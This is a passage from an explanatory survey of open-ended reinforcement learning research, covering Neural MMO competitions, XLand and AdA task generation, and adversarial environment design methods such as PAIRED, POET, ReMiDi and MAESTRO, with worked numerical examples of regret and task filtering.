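The 2021 version adds armour and scripted characters. Some of these characters flee when attacked, some fight back and some hunt. Agents trained on maps of 128 by 128 tiles, with up to 256 agents present, first learned to forage and explore, then to fight one another, and finally to kill the scripted characters that don't fight back, which yields experience and armour. The only reward was −1 for dying.

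The team attributes this sequence to an autocurriculum. That explanation fits fighting well, because fighting is useful only when there are others to rob or fend off. It is weaker for the third skill, hunting harmless characters, which a lone agent might also learn. Only a control run without competitors could show whether it would.

Agents' average lifetime rose while they learned to forage, then fell as they learned to fight, even though they were becoming more capable. The amount of armour they collected kept rising throughout. Like reward in hide-and-seek, lifetime was a poor measure of progress.

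The experiments on map variety come closest to showing what longer training does. Agents trained on a single map lived 66 ticks there but 53 on unseen maps, so some of what they had learned was specific to that map. Agents trained on 32 maps lived about 62 ticks on both familiar and unfamiliar maps. Their lifetimes had settled by 50,000 rounds of 1,024 ticks, and training continued to about 110,000 rounds. This looks like levelling off, though lifetimes could also stay flat while agents kept improving against one another. Agents trained on 16,384 maps, in a slightly shorter run, defeated scripted characters for equipment three times as often as those trained on 32. The increase therefore came with more varied maps, although the team did not control training time precisely.

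On maps of 1,024 by 1,024 tiles, more training made the agents worse. Scripted bots suggest that the agents still had much to learn. One bot plans the best nearby route to food and water and ignores other agents. Another also forages, but attacks weaker neighbours and flees from stronger ones. Each policy in the table shared its world with copies of itself.

| Map and type of agent | Trained agent's lifetime | Scripted bot's lifetime |
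|---|---|---|
| Small map, foraging only | 132 | 252 |
| Small map, foraging and combat | 52 | 77 |
| Large map, foraging only | 356 | 3,224 |
| Large map, foraging and combat | 57 | 426 |

The Neural MMO paper describes its bots as far from optimal. The combat agent trained on the small map also survived longer on the large map (73 ticks) than the agent trained there. Both agents played the same game, so the problem was learning in the larger world, not a shortage of affordances.

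Making training more stable helped raise the trained combat agent's rating from 1,150 to 1,600. On this scale, the scripted combat bot is set at 1,500 and a 100-point lead means winning 95 per cent of the time. The team rated agents against bots and other submissions, so the scores don't measure how the agents would fare against people.

Team play added little complexity. Suarez and colleagues trained 128 agents in teams of four. The agents learned nothing significant until the researchers prevented teammates from hurting each other and added a reward for attacking. The teams then split into pairs to fight other pairs, a strategy the researchers describe as not particularly sophisticated.

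### From survival to tasks

Competitions brought in hundreds of other teams. In the 2022 NeurIPS challenge, 16 populations competed in a version with new equipment and trading. The challenge drew 500 participants and more than 1,600 submissions (Liu et al.). The entries improved greatly on earlier agents, but Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) write in *Neural MMO 2.0* that even the best did not learn to use all the game's systems, and that specialisation within teams remained limited. They suspect that survival is too broad a goal and "invariably promotes dominant strategies".

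This is a serious problem for the original idea. The designers had added professions, tools, a market and three combat styles that counter one another as in rock-paper-scissors, but the pressure to survive did not lead agents to use them all.

Version 2.0 let researchers set tasks, such as equipping an entire team with armour and weapons of a given level, but added no new game mechanics. It measured skill by how many unfamiliar tasks an agent could complete. It also moved away from an endless world, since each agent now received a task at the start of an episode.

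*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes the first contest on these terms. Entrants could train on 1,297 tasks for the equivalent of eight hours on one A100 GPU. In the final, nine policies controlled 14 agents each in the same worlds and were tested on 63 mostly difficult tasks. The best entry completed 25 per cent, against 6 per cent for the organisers' baseline. It completed only 17 per cent when all 128 agents were copies of it, because strong neighbours hindered it.

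The two winning teams succeeded partly by limiting their agents' actions. Both switched off the actions for giving away items and gold, and one also stopped its agents from attacking neutral characters, since those fights often killed them. One of the teams thought the main obstacle was that hard tasks rarely gave any reward, and found that a bonus for causing new kinds of events helped. Across 86 entries in the preliminary round, the rankings by tasks completed and by average lifespan had a correlation of 0.91, so survival still accounted for much of what the contest measured.

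Low scores after eight hours do not establish a plateau, and later work has greatly extended training. In *Meta MMO*, the developer kywch (2024) reports runs of a billion steps on a gaming desktop and a single network that plays several small games built on Neural MMO. Neural MMO 3 is now part of PufferLib, a library of fast training tools that Suarez develops. In *PufferLib 2.0*, Suarez (2025) mentions a run of 640 billion steps in a little over three days on six consumer graphics cards. That is about 12,000 years of play and some 29,000 times as many steps as the longest run in the organisers' retraining of the leading 2023 entries. Suarez cites the run to show scale and speed, so it is unclear whether the agents learned anything beyond the three skills of 2021. Such runs make it practical to test this, for example by playing late agents against archived ones.

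### Letting success change the crowd

In Neural MMO, researchers set the maximum number of agents in a world. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Leibo also co-wrote, a subpopulation grows after its average return rises and shrinks after its return falls. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that income and population were linked in this way. The paper reports that the changing population pressure pushed agents into behaviour they would not otherwise have reached, and that the method exploited gains from division of labour better than self-play did.

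On the map with 800 forest tiles, a cap of 20 agents keeps food plentiful however long training lasts, so the agents have little reason to improve. Under a Malthusian rule, those 20 would instead multiply until food ran short at around 100. A group that then found a more efficient route would grow at the expense of the others. The rule keeps the pressure high without anyone having to choose the right cap, but it does not add affordances. Once no group can find a better way to feed itself, the population could stay at the limit indefinitely with the same strategies.

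Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé change the reward instead of the number of agents. They give each agent a string of abstract genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus each other agent's payoff, weighted by the share of genes the two have in common. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. Helping then raises the helper's reward if the two share more than half their genes, because 2 times that share exceeds 1. This is Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology. In a test with 64 agents, one for each combination of six two-valued genes, cooperation followed the rule closely, and without the shared reward all the agents stopped cooperating.

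Neural MMO only separates populations that share a network from populations that do not, whereas shared genes would allow degrees of loyalty. In one example from Rosseau and colleagues, type A shares 60 per cent of its genes with both B and C, which share only 20 per cent with each other. When food is scarce, B and C might become enemies. A has reason to help both, and might mediate between them or join one against the other.

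A planned test of this idea in Neural MMO would start from a single agent. Reproduction would be an action that uses up a quarter of the parent's health and resources, and the offspring's genes could mutate. Population size would depend on the agents' decisions as well as on the food supply. Under one of the three proposed rewards, an agent is rewarded for every tick on which a copy of its genotype, or a related one, is still alive. This is again a very broad survival goal, the kind that Suárez and colleagues blame for dominant strategies, so shared genes may not be enough to make agents use the rest of the game.

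## XLand: a large space of generated tasks

Neural MMO gave every agent the same broad goal, survival, and much of the game went unused. XLand, a DeepMind simulator, instead generates billions of small tasks with different goals, so no single strategy is enough. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a changing selection of these tasks and tested them on others. They call the learning process potentially open-ended, "limited only by the expressivity of the environment space and the agent's neural network".

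### Worlds, goals and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of *co-players*, the other agents in the same episode. The world is the starting state, and its floor has up to six levels, with ramps between them and walls around the edge. It contains movable objects in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab). Players can carry objects, and each has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player, which reappears three seconds later where it started.

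Each game has two or three players, and each player has a goal. A player earns 1 point for every step at which its goal is true. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the highest possible score is 900. The agent sees a first-person picture and a description of its own goal. It can't see the other players' goals or its own points, so it has to work out from the picture whether it has met its goal.

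Goals use only four relations:

| Relation | When it is true |
|---|---|
| near(a, b) | a is within a metre of b |
| on(a, b) | The player or object a touches the top of floor b |
| see(a, b) | b is in player a's field of view, or nothing blocks the line between two objects |
| hold(a, b) | Player a is holding object b |

Filling in the blanks with nine objects (slabs never appear in goals), two players and five floor colours gives 212 basic statements. "Not" reverses a statement, "and" joins statements into an *option*, and "or" joins options into a goal. For example, the goal "hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere), or see(me, opponent)" has two options, and the player scores whenever either is true.

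Hide-and-seek needs one statement per player:

- Seeker: see(me, opponent)
- Hider: not(see(opponent, me))

In each goal, "me" is the player who has that goal, so both goals depend on whether the seeker can see the hider, and exactly one player scores at every step. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) also describes a symmetrical version, in which both players have the goal "see(me, opponent) and not(see(opponent, me))". Neither version has the preparation phase or permanent locks of OpenAI's game. A frozen object comes loose after five seconds, so hiders would struggle to wall themselves in.

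The team also measures how competitive each game is. It lists every combination of true and false for the statements in the goals, keeps those in which at least one player scores, and calculates the share of these in which another player doesn't. Suppose one player wants to hold the yellow sphere and the other wants to be near the yellow pyramid. At least one player scores in three of the four combinations, and only one player scores in two of those three, so the game's competitiveness is 2/3. Hide-and-seek has a competitiveness of 1, and a game in which both players want the yellow sphere near the yellow pyramid has a competitiveness of 0.

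Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 statements, combined into goals that each have three options of three statements, give more than 10³⁷ two-player games. A floor of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

### Choosing tasks for the agent

Most of these tasks would teach a given agent nothing, because they are too easy or too hard for it. DeepMind's solution, *dynamic task generation*, proposes tasks at random and keeps those that suit the agent's current ability. Before accepting a task, the system has the agent play it ten times and has a control player, which acts at random, do the same. The task must pass three tests:

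- The agent rarely gets a high score.
- The agent usually beats the random player by some margin.
- The random player does badly.

Stooke and colleagues give example thresholds. The agent must never score above 450 in its ten episodes, it must beat the random player by more than 2 points in all ten, and the random player must average less than 5. With these thresholds, four invented tasks would fare as follows:

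| Task | Agent's scores | Random player's average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a sphere two floors up | 0 every time | 0 | Rejected as too hard |
| Hold a sphere behind a wall | 40 to 300 | 1 | Accepted |
| Hold a sphere in plain view | 600 to 850 | 3 | Rejected as too easy |
| Stay near a sphere that starts beside the player | 300 to 440 | 200 | Rejected because acting at random is good enough |

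A task can never pass if the agent always scores zero on it, because the agent has to beat the random player. The agent therefore has to learn new behaviour from tasks it can already do a little. The team hopes that XLand is smooth enough for this, meaning that small changes to a world or goal change a task's difficulty only slightly.

Many of the worlds come from a similar process. The team trained an agent on the fixed goal of getting near a particular object, starting in a single open room. The system repeatedly made altered copies of the existing worlds and kept a copy if the agent scored in at least one of 100 episodes but in fewer than half. As the agent got better at navigating, the worlds gained long routes, forks and narrow paths that were easy to fall off.

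### Training over five generations

The best thresholds for a beginner may hold back a more advanced agent, so the thresholds also change during training. Several agents train side by side, each with its own thresholds and tasks. The system periodically compares them on separate validation tasks. If one agent does at least as well as another on every measure, and clearly better overall, the system replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one, including its network weights, tasks and thresholds. It then randomly adjusts some of the copied thresholds. DeepMind calls this *population based training*, but unlike in the population training that protects against cycles, these agents never play one another.

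Agents also explore too little early in training. An agent that happens to reach a rewarding state does best to touch nothing, because it can't see its points and any change might end them. The team therefore used *self reward-play* in the first two generations. If the goal is near(purple sphere, yellow cube), the agent earns a point by bringing the two objects together. The goal then flips to not(near(purple sphere, yellow cube)), so the agent earns the next point by separating them, and so on. Stooke and colleagues compare this to self-play in which one agent takes both sides in turn. Self reward-play rewards agents for changing things, but it doesn't teach them to stay in a rewarding state, which the real score requires.

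The team trained five generations of agents. For its first 4 billion steps, each generation after the first partly imitated the best agent of the previous one. That agent also joined the pool of co-players, which had started with one player that never moved and one that acted at random. By the fifth generation, the pool held these two players and four earlier agents. From the third generation on, the agents trained on the real score.

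According to DeepMind's summary, each agent in the final generation experienced 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks, 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. That is about 65 episodes per task and about 850 years of play in total. At the reported 50,000 steps a second on eight of Google's AI chips, this much experience would take about 46 days.

XLand's training is only partly an autocurriculum. The agents face opponents produced by earlier training, and the pool gets stronger with each generation. But those opponents are frozen, so they don't adapt to the learner, and much of the rising difficulty comes from the task filter. In later generations the filter selected stronger co-players, more competitive games and goals with fewer options, although it wasn't explicitly designed to favor any of these.

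### What the agents could do

The main test used 11,746 tasks, made up of 1,678 world-game pairs, each played with seven different co-players. None of the worlds or games had appeared in training, and the team also excluded recoloured versions of the games.

*Participation* is the share of tasks on which the agent scores at least one point. It does not measure how well the agent plays, since scoring 1 point in 900 steps counts the same as scoring 900.

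The *normalised score* measures how well an agent plays. A raw score of 300 could be excellent for a hard goal and poor for an easy one. The team therefore divides the agent's score by the best score that any mixture of agents from a reference set achieves on the same goal, against the least helpful co-players in that set. If the reference agents reach 400 and the new agent reaches 328, its normalised score is 82 per cent.

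The team reports *percentiles* of the normalised scores across tasks, because an average could hide failures. A 10th percentile of 82 per cent means that the agent scores at least 82 per cent on 90 per cent of the test tasks. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile up to the 50th (the median) and higher at one or more of them.

| Measure | Generation 2 | Generation 5 |
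|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

Much of the gain came from the change of objective. Generation 2 had learned to reach goals but not to stay there, and generation 3, which trained on the real score, quickly overtook it. The reference set for this test consisted of fixed agents from earlier in the project, so a median of 112 per cent means that the agent usually beat those agents' best result. Like an Elo rating, this number doesn't show how far the agent is from the best possible play.

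Participation, by contrast, could hardly rise further. Nearly all the remaining 5 per cent of tasks required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which the team considers impossible even for a human without the opponent's help. In one other task, a physics bug had put the object out of reach.

The team also tested the method with parts removed. In a set-up like that of generation 3, over 20 billion steps, replacing population based training with fixed settings cut the 10th-percentile score by about 20 per cent. Also using a simpler network cut it by about another 30 per cent. Removing only dynamic task generation cut the score by about 65 per cent. In the early phase, an agent with neither task filtering nor self reward-play learned nothing useful. The choice of tasks thus mattered more than any other part the team tested, and training on a huge supply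 of random tasks worked poorly by itself.

Starting a new generation also helped. The team kept training generation 4 alongside generation 5, and the newer agents performed better after the same amount of extra training. Continuing with only the older agents would have made the process look closer to a plateau than it was.

### Games outside the training set

DeepMind's researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The final agent scored at least one point on 36 of them and averaged 585 out of 900.

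For hide-and-seek, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the agent during the last generation and had each play every other in 1,000 worlds. Later copies were better both as hiders and as seekers, with no sign of forgetting. Progress switched several times between periods when only the hiders improved and periods when only the seekers did. This pattern resembles an arms race, although the copies had never trained against one another and hide-and-seek was not among the training games. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the skills came from other games, in which the agent might need to see a player who was pursuing a different goal. Alternating progress therefore does not by itself show that two sides are driving each other's improvement.

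The final agent's strategies were fairly simple. As a hider, it moved away from the seeker, often up a ramp and to the far side of a platform. As a seeker, it followed the hider closely. These strategies are closer to the first of OpenAI's six stages than to the later ones.

The agent could also handle some unfamiliar physical problems. In one task, it had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor in a world with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab and walked up it. DeepMind warns that such behaviour often looks accidental, although it occurs consistently.

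Other tasks exposed gaps in the agents' abilities. One game worked like rock-paper-scissors, with purple countering yellow, black countering purple and yellow countering black. The opponent always tried to hold the yellow sphere, so the agent could have scored without a fight by picking up the purple one. Neither generation 4 nor generation 5 deliberately looked for it. Generation 4 picked up spheres more or less at random, while generation 5 stole the yellow sphere and held on to it. Stealing the sphere is a general strategy of taking what the opponent wants, and it scores because the opponent is left with nothing.

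In another task, a co-player followed the agent everywhere, and the agent had to lead it to a certain floor. The agent never did, because it did not experiment with how the co-player would react. It also failed when it had to build several ramps, and it fell into a chasm with no way out. None of the training worlds had contained a place that a player could not leave.

The final agent trained for another 100 million steps, about 30 minutes, separately on each of a selection of the hand-written tasks. Its average score rose from 39 to 77 per cent of the maximum of 900 points. Agents that started from scratch reached 9 per cent in the same time and scored nothing on most of the tasks. The further training also taught the agent to lead the follower in the easier version of that task. The agent transferred much better than OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, though its new tasks shared their controls,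 physics and goal language with its training tasks.

### Whether new combinations need new skills

The fine-tuning result counts against the claim that only the environment and the network limit the process. The network and the simulator stayed the same, yet half an hour of practice nearly doubled the agent's score. So at the end of the fifth generation, the agent's ability was limited at least partly by which tasks the training had selected and how long it had spent on them. A sixth generation might have closed the gap, but the team trained only five, so its results don't show whether progress would have continued.

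Even if the environment is the only limit, it may be a tighter one than 10³⁷ games suggests, because that number counts goals that reward different things, not the abilities they require. There are about 1.6 million ways to choose three of the 212 statements for a single option, but nearly all of them call on the same few skills, such as finding a route, recognising an object, carrying it, putting it down and getting in someone's way. An agent that can hold a purple cube near a yellow pyramid needs no new skill to hold a black cube there. Recolouring accounts for little of the total, since a game has at most 216 recolourings, and the larger overlap is in what the player has to do.

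Some combinations do create a problem that their parts lack. In one hand-written task, the black and yellow cubes must each be near the purple cube but not near each other. Each condition is easy to meet alone, but together they force the player to put the cubes in a line with purple in the middle. The agent moved the cubes around until it happened on a correct arrangement after about 50 seconds, and then it stopped.

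I find this the most telling example because it supports both sides. The combination was harder than its parts, so a space of combinations can require more than its ingredients do separately. But the agent solved it by shuffling objects until the scene matched the goal, a method that would work on many other tasks. With millions of different tasks, training favours one general method that does fairly well everywhere, rather than a special skill for each task. Past a certain point, adding combinations could mostly give the agent more chances to use the same method.

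The agent fell into the chasm because the generator only makes worlds in which players can always get back. Training on more worlds from that generator would not have taught it caution. The 11,746 test tasks came from essentially the same generator, so they measure how well the agent handles new combinations of familiar things. There are fewer hand-written tasks, but they are better evidence about new skills.

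Co-players are the only part of an XLand task not drawn from a short list. Any policy can be a co-player, so a stronger opponent turns the same goal and world into a new, harder task, as in self-play. The 2021 training made little use of this. The last generation had six frozen co-players, and no opponent adapted to the learner. Like any finite game, XLand's competitive games have a ceiling on skill, but the results don't show how close the agents came to it.

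### Worlds with unknown rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind, 2023) introduced XLand 2.0, which extends the simulator with *production rules* that turn objects into others. For example, when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. A task can have several rules and can hide some or all of them, so the player may have to experiment to learn which objects to combine and which combinations destroy something it needs. The team reports more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

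The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, learned to do this within a single episode. Each episode consists of several 10- to 40-second *trials* on the same task. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Its network weights stay fixed during testing, so any improvement between trials comes from what it remembers. In early trials it tries combinations, and later it repeats the successful one more quickly.

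AdA's training also selected tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. One method extended the 2021 filters, using a player that does nothing as the control. The other kept an archive of tasks with high estimated *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. The archive method worked better, particularly when the agent had many trials.

The researchers trained the single-player version of AdA on a pool of 25 billion tasks for 100 billion steps. On more than 80 per cent of the test tasks, it did better when it had more trials. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved with experience about as fast as human players did. The humans reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison of how fast they improved is more reliable than the comparison of how well they scored. The humans solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One of these required using one object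 as a tool to move another, which the researchers describe as extremely rare in XLand. As in 2021, the agent lacked a skill that its training tasks had seldom required.

Two further experiments varied the number of tasks and their complexity separately. In one, DeepMind compared a pool of 25 billion tasks (50,000 worlds times 500,000 games) with a pool of 200 million (4,000 worlds times 50,000 games). The same network did better with the larger pool, and the difference was greater for the larger of the two networks tested, which suggests that large networks overfit a small pool. In the other, the researchers trained agents on two equally large sets of tasks that differed in complexity, for example in whether the terrain was flat or uneven. They found that low complexity can limit how much a larger network helps.

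More combinations therefore help, but the second result suggests that they can't replace harder tasks. The researchers conclude that settings with unbounded complexity, "such as multi-agent systems", may be particularly important for further scaling. Their work offers little evidence on this, because the comparisons of pool size and complexity used a single player, and AdA's two-player version trained only on cooperative and single-player tasks. Its agents learned to divide the work, which a random partner could not do, but they had no rival to raise the difficulty.

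The paper does not report a clear plateau either. The team ended training before its networks of different sizes stopped improving, although progress had slowed for all of them. Scores rose steadily with network size and memory length across the range tested.

### Open copies and learned worlds

Few groups could afford such experiments. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the idea as free software in a 2D grid world without realistic physics. It includes millions of ready-made tasks and can simulate millions of steps a second, compared with about 50,000 for each XLand agent in 2021. They report that the tasks are challenging for their baseline agents. The speed makes it practical to vary the number and complexity of tasks separately over many runs, but a grid world leaves out physical accidents, such as a thrown slab landing where it can serve as a ramp.

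Recent work at Google DeepMind changes the ingredients themselves. *SIMA 2* (2025) presents an agent that acts in many 3D video games and in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3. Genie 3 is a *world model*, a neural network that generates an interactive environment from a text description or initial images. The SIMA team demonstrates that the agent can improve itself in these generated worlds, and expects better world models and better agents to advance each other.

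In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, an associate professor at the university, calls SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded. XLand's agents played many games, but always with the same controls, physics and few objects. Separate video games have much less in common, so success across them is better evidence of general skill than success on another XLand game.

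A learned world model such as Genie 3 doesn't build its worlds from a fixed list like XLand's 212 statements, and nobody can calculate in advance everything those worlds let an agent do. That does not make the supply of skills unlimited, because the model can generate a new landscape for every episode and still offer the same few things to do in each. It could also reproduce physics badly enough to reward tricks that work nowhere else, as OpenAI's simulator did when it let seekers surf on boxes. The number of worlds is therefore as poor a measure of the variety of skills an agent can learn from Genie 3 as the number of games was for XLand. A better test would be to train two copies of the same agent, one on many generated worlds and one on a few, and compare them on tasks that need an action neither had practised.

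## Environments built by an adversary

Self-play needs a contest. Solving a maze alone isn't one, but it becomes one if a second program designs the maze. This program, usually called the *adversary*, gets a reward that depends on how the learner does, so over many mazes it learns which layouts earn it more reward. XLand's filters only choose among tasks that a generator has already produced, whereas an adversary learns to design the tasks itself.

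Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In *unsupervised environment design*, a developer leaves some settings of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls, and an algorithm chooses which settings the agent trains on. The simplest algorithm chooses them at random, but randomly placed walls seldom line up into corridors, so the agent rarely meets anything like a maze.

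### Why failure is the wrong reward

The obvious way to train an adversary is to reward it when the learner fails. Dennis and colleagues found that adversaries trained this way built mazes nobody could solve, since their surest strategy was to wall in the goal. The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged hopping robot whose adversary could push on its joints. Over 300 rounds of training, the team raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's to equal strength. The robot's reward then fell to zero and stayed there, another case of disengagement.

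*Regret* removes the incentive to build impossible environments:

regret = best return that any policy could get in this environment − the learner's return

Regret is zero in an impossible maze, because no policy could do better than the learner. It is also zero in a maze that the learner already solves by the shortest route. Regret is high only where success is possible and the learner falls short of it.

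The best possible return is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. They call their method PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The learner is the protagonist, and the second agent, the antagonist, is on the adversary's side. Both agents try each new environment several times, and the estimate is:

estimated regret = the second agent's best return − the learner's average return

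The adversary and the second agent train to raise this number, and the learner trains to lower it. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 point minus 0.01 for each step, and failing earns nothing. Four invented mazes would then compare as follows:

| Maze | Learner's average return | Second agent's best return | Adversary's reward if paid for failure | Adversary's reward if paid for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
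| Easy, with the goal 5 steps away | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Impossible, with the goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful, with the goal 20 steps away | 0.08 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.72 |
| Harder, with the goal 60 steps away | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The learner solves the useful maze once in ten attempts. An adversary rewarded for the learner's failure loses a little each time the learner succeeds, so it does better with the impossible maze. An adversary rewarded for regret does best with the useful maze. The harder maze gives it less reward because even the second agent needs 60 steps to solve it. Dennis and colleagues point out that any bonus for speed has this effect, so the adversary gains most from the easiest task that the learner fails and the second agent solves. Once the learner also takes the 20-step route, regret on the useful maze drops to zero and the harder maze gives the most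 reward.

If neither agent can solve the harder maze yet, its estimated regret is zero although its true regret is 0.40, so the adversary has no reason to offer it. The estimate can also be high merely because an environment happens to suit one agent. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, found that in a car-racing game PAIRED often built simple tracks that happened to suit the second driver. His thesis develops alternatives that store random environments with high estimated regret and replay them, or make small edits to them. DeepMind also replayed high-regret tasks from an archive when training AdA.

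Dennis and colleagues tested agents trained with PAIRED on mazes designed by people. The agents solved the maze called Labyrinth in 40 per cent of attempts and the one called Maze in 18 per cent. Agents trained against an adversary that was rewarded when they failed succeeded in 10 per cent and zero, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. Each rate comes from 50 attempts, ten for each of five training runs, so 18 per cent is nine successes. The PAIRED agents still failed most of the time, but PAIRED was the only method whose mazes kept gaining longer solvable routes during training.

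### Obstacle courses that evolve

An earlier system did without a trained adversary and relied on random changes and a filter. In Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, the learner is a simulated two-legged walker that crosses an obstacle course from left to right. It earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, and a course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points. POET starts with one walker on flat ground and then repeats four steps:

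- It copies courses on which the walker already scores at least 200, and randomly changes the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the stairs or the roughness of the ground.
- It keeps a new course only if the score on it is between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. Among the rest, it favours those least like earlier courses.
- It trains each walker on its own course.
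- It periodically tests walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker with a copy of any that does better there.

The sequence of courses made a large difference. The team took three hard courses that POET's walkers had crossed and trained new walkers directly on them with the same learning algorithm, five times each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling was penalized more than standing still.

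Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) report in *Enhanced POET* that the original system stops producing new challenges after about 20,000 iterations, although the full title of the 2019 paper describes it as "endlessly" generating environments. Its courses consist of a few obstacle types with regular shapes, and each setting has a maximum, so the system gradually runs out of courses worth adding.

The new version draws the ground with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add parts to this network, so it can in principle describe any landscape. But courses no longer have a short list of settings to compare, so the team needed another way to recognise a new one. They run every past and present walker on each course and rank the walkers. A course is new if it changes the ranking. Suppose walker A shuffles along efficiently,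 C lifts its legs high, and B is in between. On flat ground the ranks might be 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C. A longer flat course gives the same ranks, so its distance from the first is zero. A course full of stumps reverses the order, which gives a distance of √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4.

Wang and colleagues measure progress by counting the courses that were neither too hard nor too easy for all the walkers so far and that the system later solved. The original POET's count flattened after about 20,000 iterations. The new system's count was still rising almost in a straight line when the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. It rose slightly more slowly after 30,000, which the team attributes to harder courses needing more training.

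The systems compared differed in their landscapes, novelty measure and rule for swapping walkers. On the old obstacle courses, however, the new novelty measure had only matched the old one and used 82 per cent more computation, so the richer landscapes probably kept the count rising. The count is also a better measure of new courses than of new skill. The walkers tended to specialise, and a new pattern of bumps can be counted because no existing specialist is suited to it, even if crossing it takes only another variation of a familiar gait.

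### When the worst case cannot improve

Rewarding an adversary for regret can also halt training while the agent still has plenty to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) explains this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the left or right end of the fork, and the agent can't see which. The correct end earns 1 point and the wrong end loses 1. Even the best agent can only guess, which averages 0, while a policy that happened to fit that maze would earn 1. The regret therefore stays at 1 however long the agent trains.

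If the environments also include ordinary mazes, in which success earns at most 0.9 and failure earns nothing, regret on those mazes can't exceed 0.9, even for an agent that has never solved one. An adversary that maximises regret will offer each of the two T-mazes half the time and never offer an ordinary maze. An agent that solves every ordinary maze and an agent that solves none have the same worst-case regret of 1.0, so the method treats them as equally good. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. On a graph it would look just like exhaustion, but it differs from the usual causes of a plateau because the agent could still learn more from the environments, and the tasks on offer have stopped changing.

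Beukman and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called ReMiDi, works in rounds. The adversary and the agent first train until they settle on the T-mazes. ReMiDi then freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise there and bars the adversary from using environments that look the same to the agent as the T-mazes. In the next round, the adversary has to find the highest regret among the remaining environments, which are the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves regret on the earlier environments unchanged and cannot raise the worst-case regret on the rest.

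One experiment testing the training method ReMiDi has 64 levers, of which one is correct. Pulling it earns 1 point and pulling any other loses 1. The agent can see the answer in some environments but not in others, where the stakes are ten times higher. Guessing with the answer hidden averages 10 × (1/64 − 63/64), or about −9.7, so the regret is about 19.7. With the answer visible, regret is at most 2. A standard regret-based method trained almost entirely on environments with hidden answers, and its agent still guessed when it could see the right lever. ReMiDi's agent always pulled the right lever when it could see it, and did as well as the standard agent when it couldn't. In tests with four simulated robots, ReMiDi scored 257 with the ant-shaped one, while the standard method scored −50.

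Beukman and colleagues say they designed these demonstrations to contain regret that cannot be reduced. They write that such regret was not a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, either because one policy could do well everywhere or because the methods estimated regret too crudely to detect it. They expect it to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex. ReMiDi also has to know whether the agent's current observations could have come from an earlier environment. The team could calculate this exactly in its tests, but it would be hard in a complex simulator.

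Contests could make the problem more common, because opponents hide things. A seeker in front of two closed doors, with a hider behind one of them, faces the same choice as an agent in a T-maze.

### Choosing the opponent as well

In a two-player game, the difficulty depends on the opponent and the environment together. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses both at once. It keeps a growing population of co-players, and each has its own store of environments in which the learner's regret against that co-player is high. An invented example from a shooting game shows why the choice has to be joint:

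| Co-player | Regret in an open arena | Regret in an arena full of walls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Ambusher | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.70 | |

The chaser has the higher average regret of the two co-players, and the arena full of walls has the higher average of the two arenas. Picking each separately pairs the chaser with the walls, which gives a regret of 0.5. The best training for this learner is the ambusher among the walls, with a regret of 0.9.

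Samvelyan tested MAESTRO in ten training runs of a laser-tag game and five of a car-racing game. As training went on, the laser-tag arenas acquired more walls and the race tracks more sharp turns. This increase in the curriculum's complexity doesn't by itself show that the agents became more skilled. To measure skill, Samvelyan matched the agents against those trained by other methods, and against specialists trained on a single laser-tag level or Formula 1 track. He describes the agents as progressively more robust and general.

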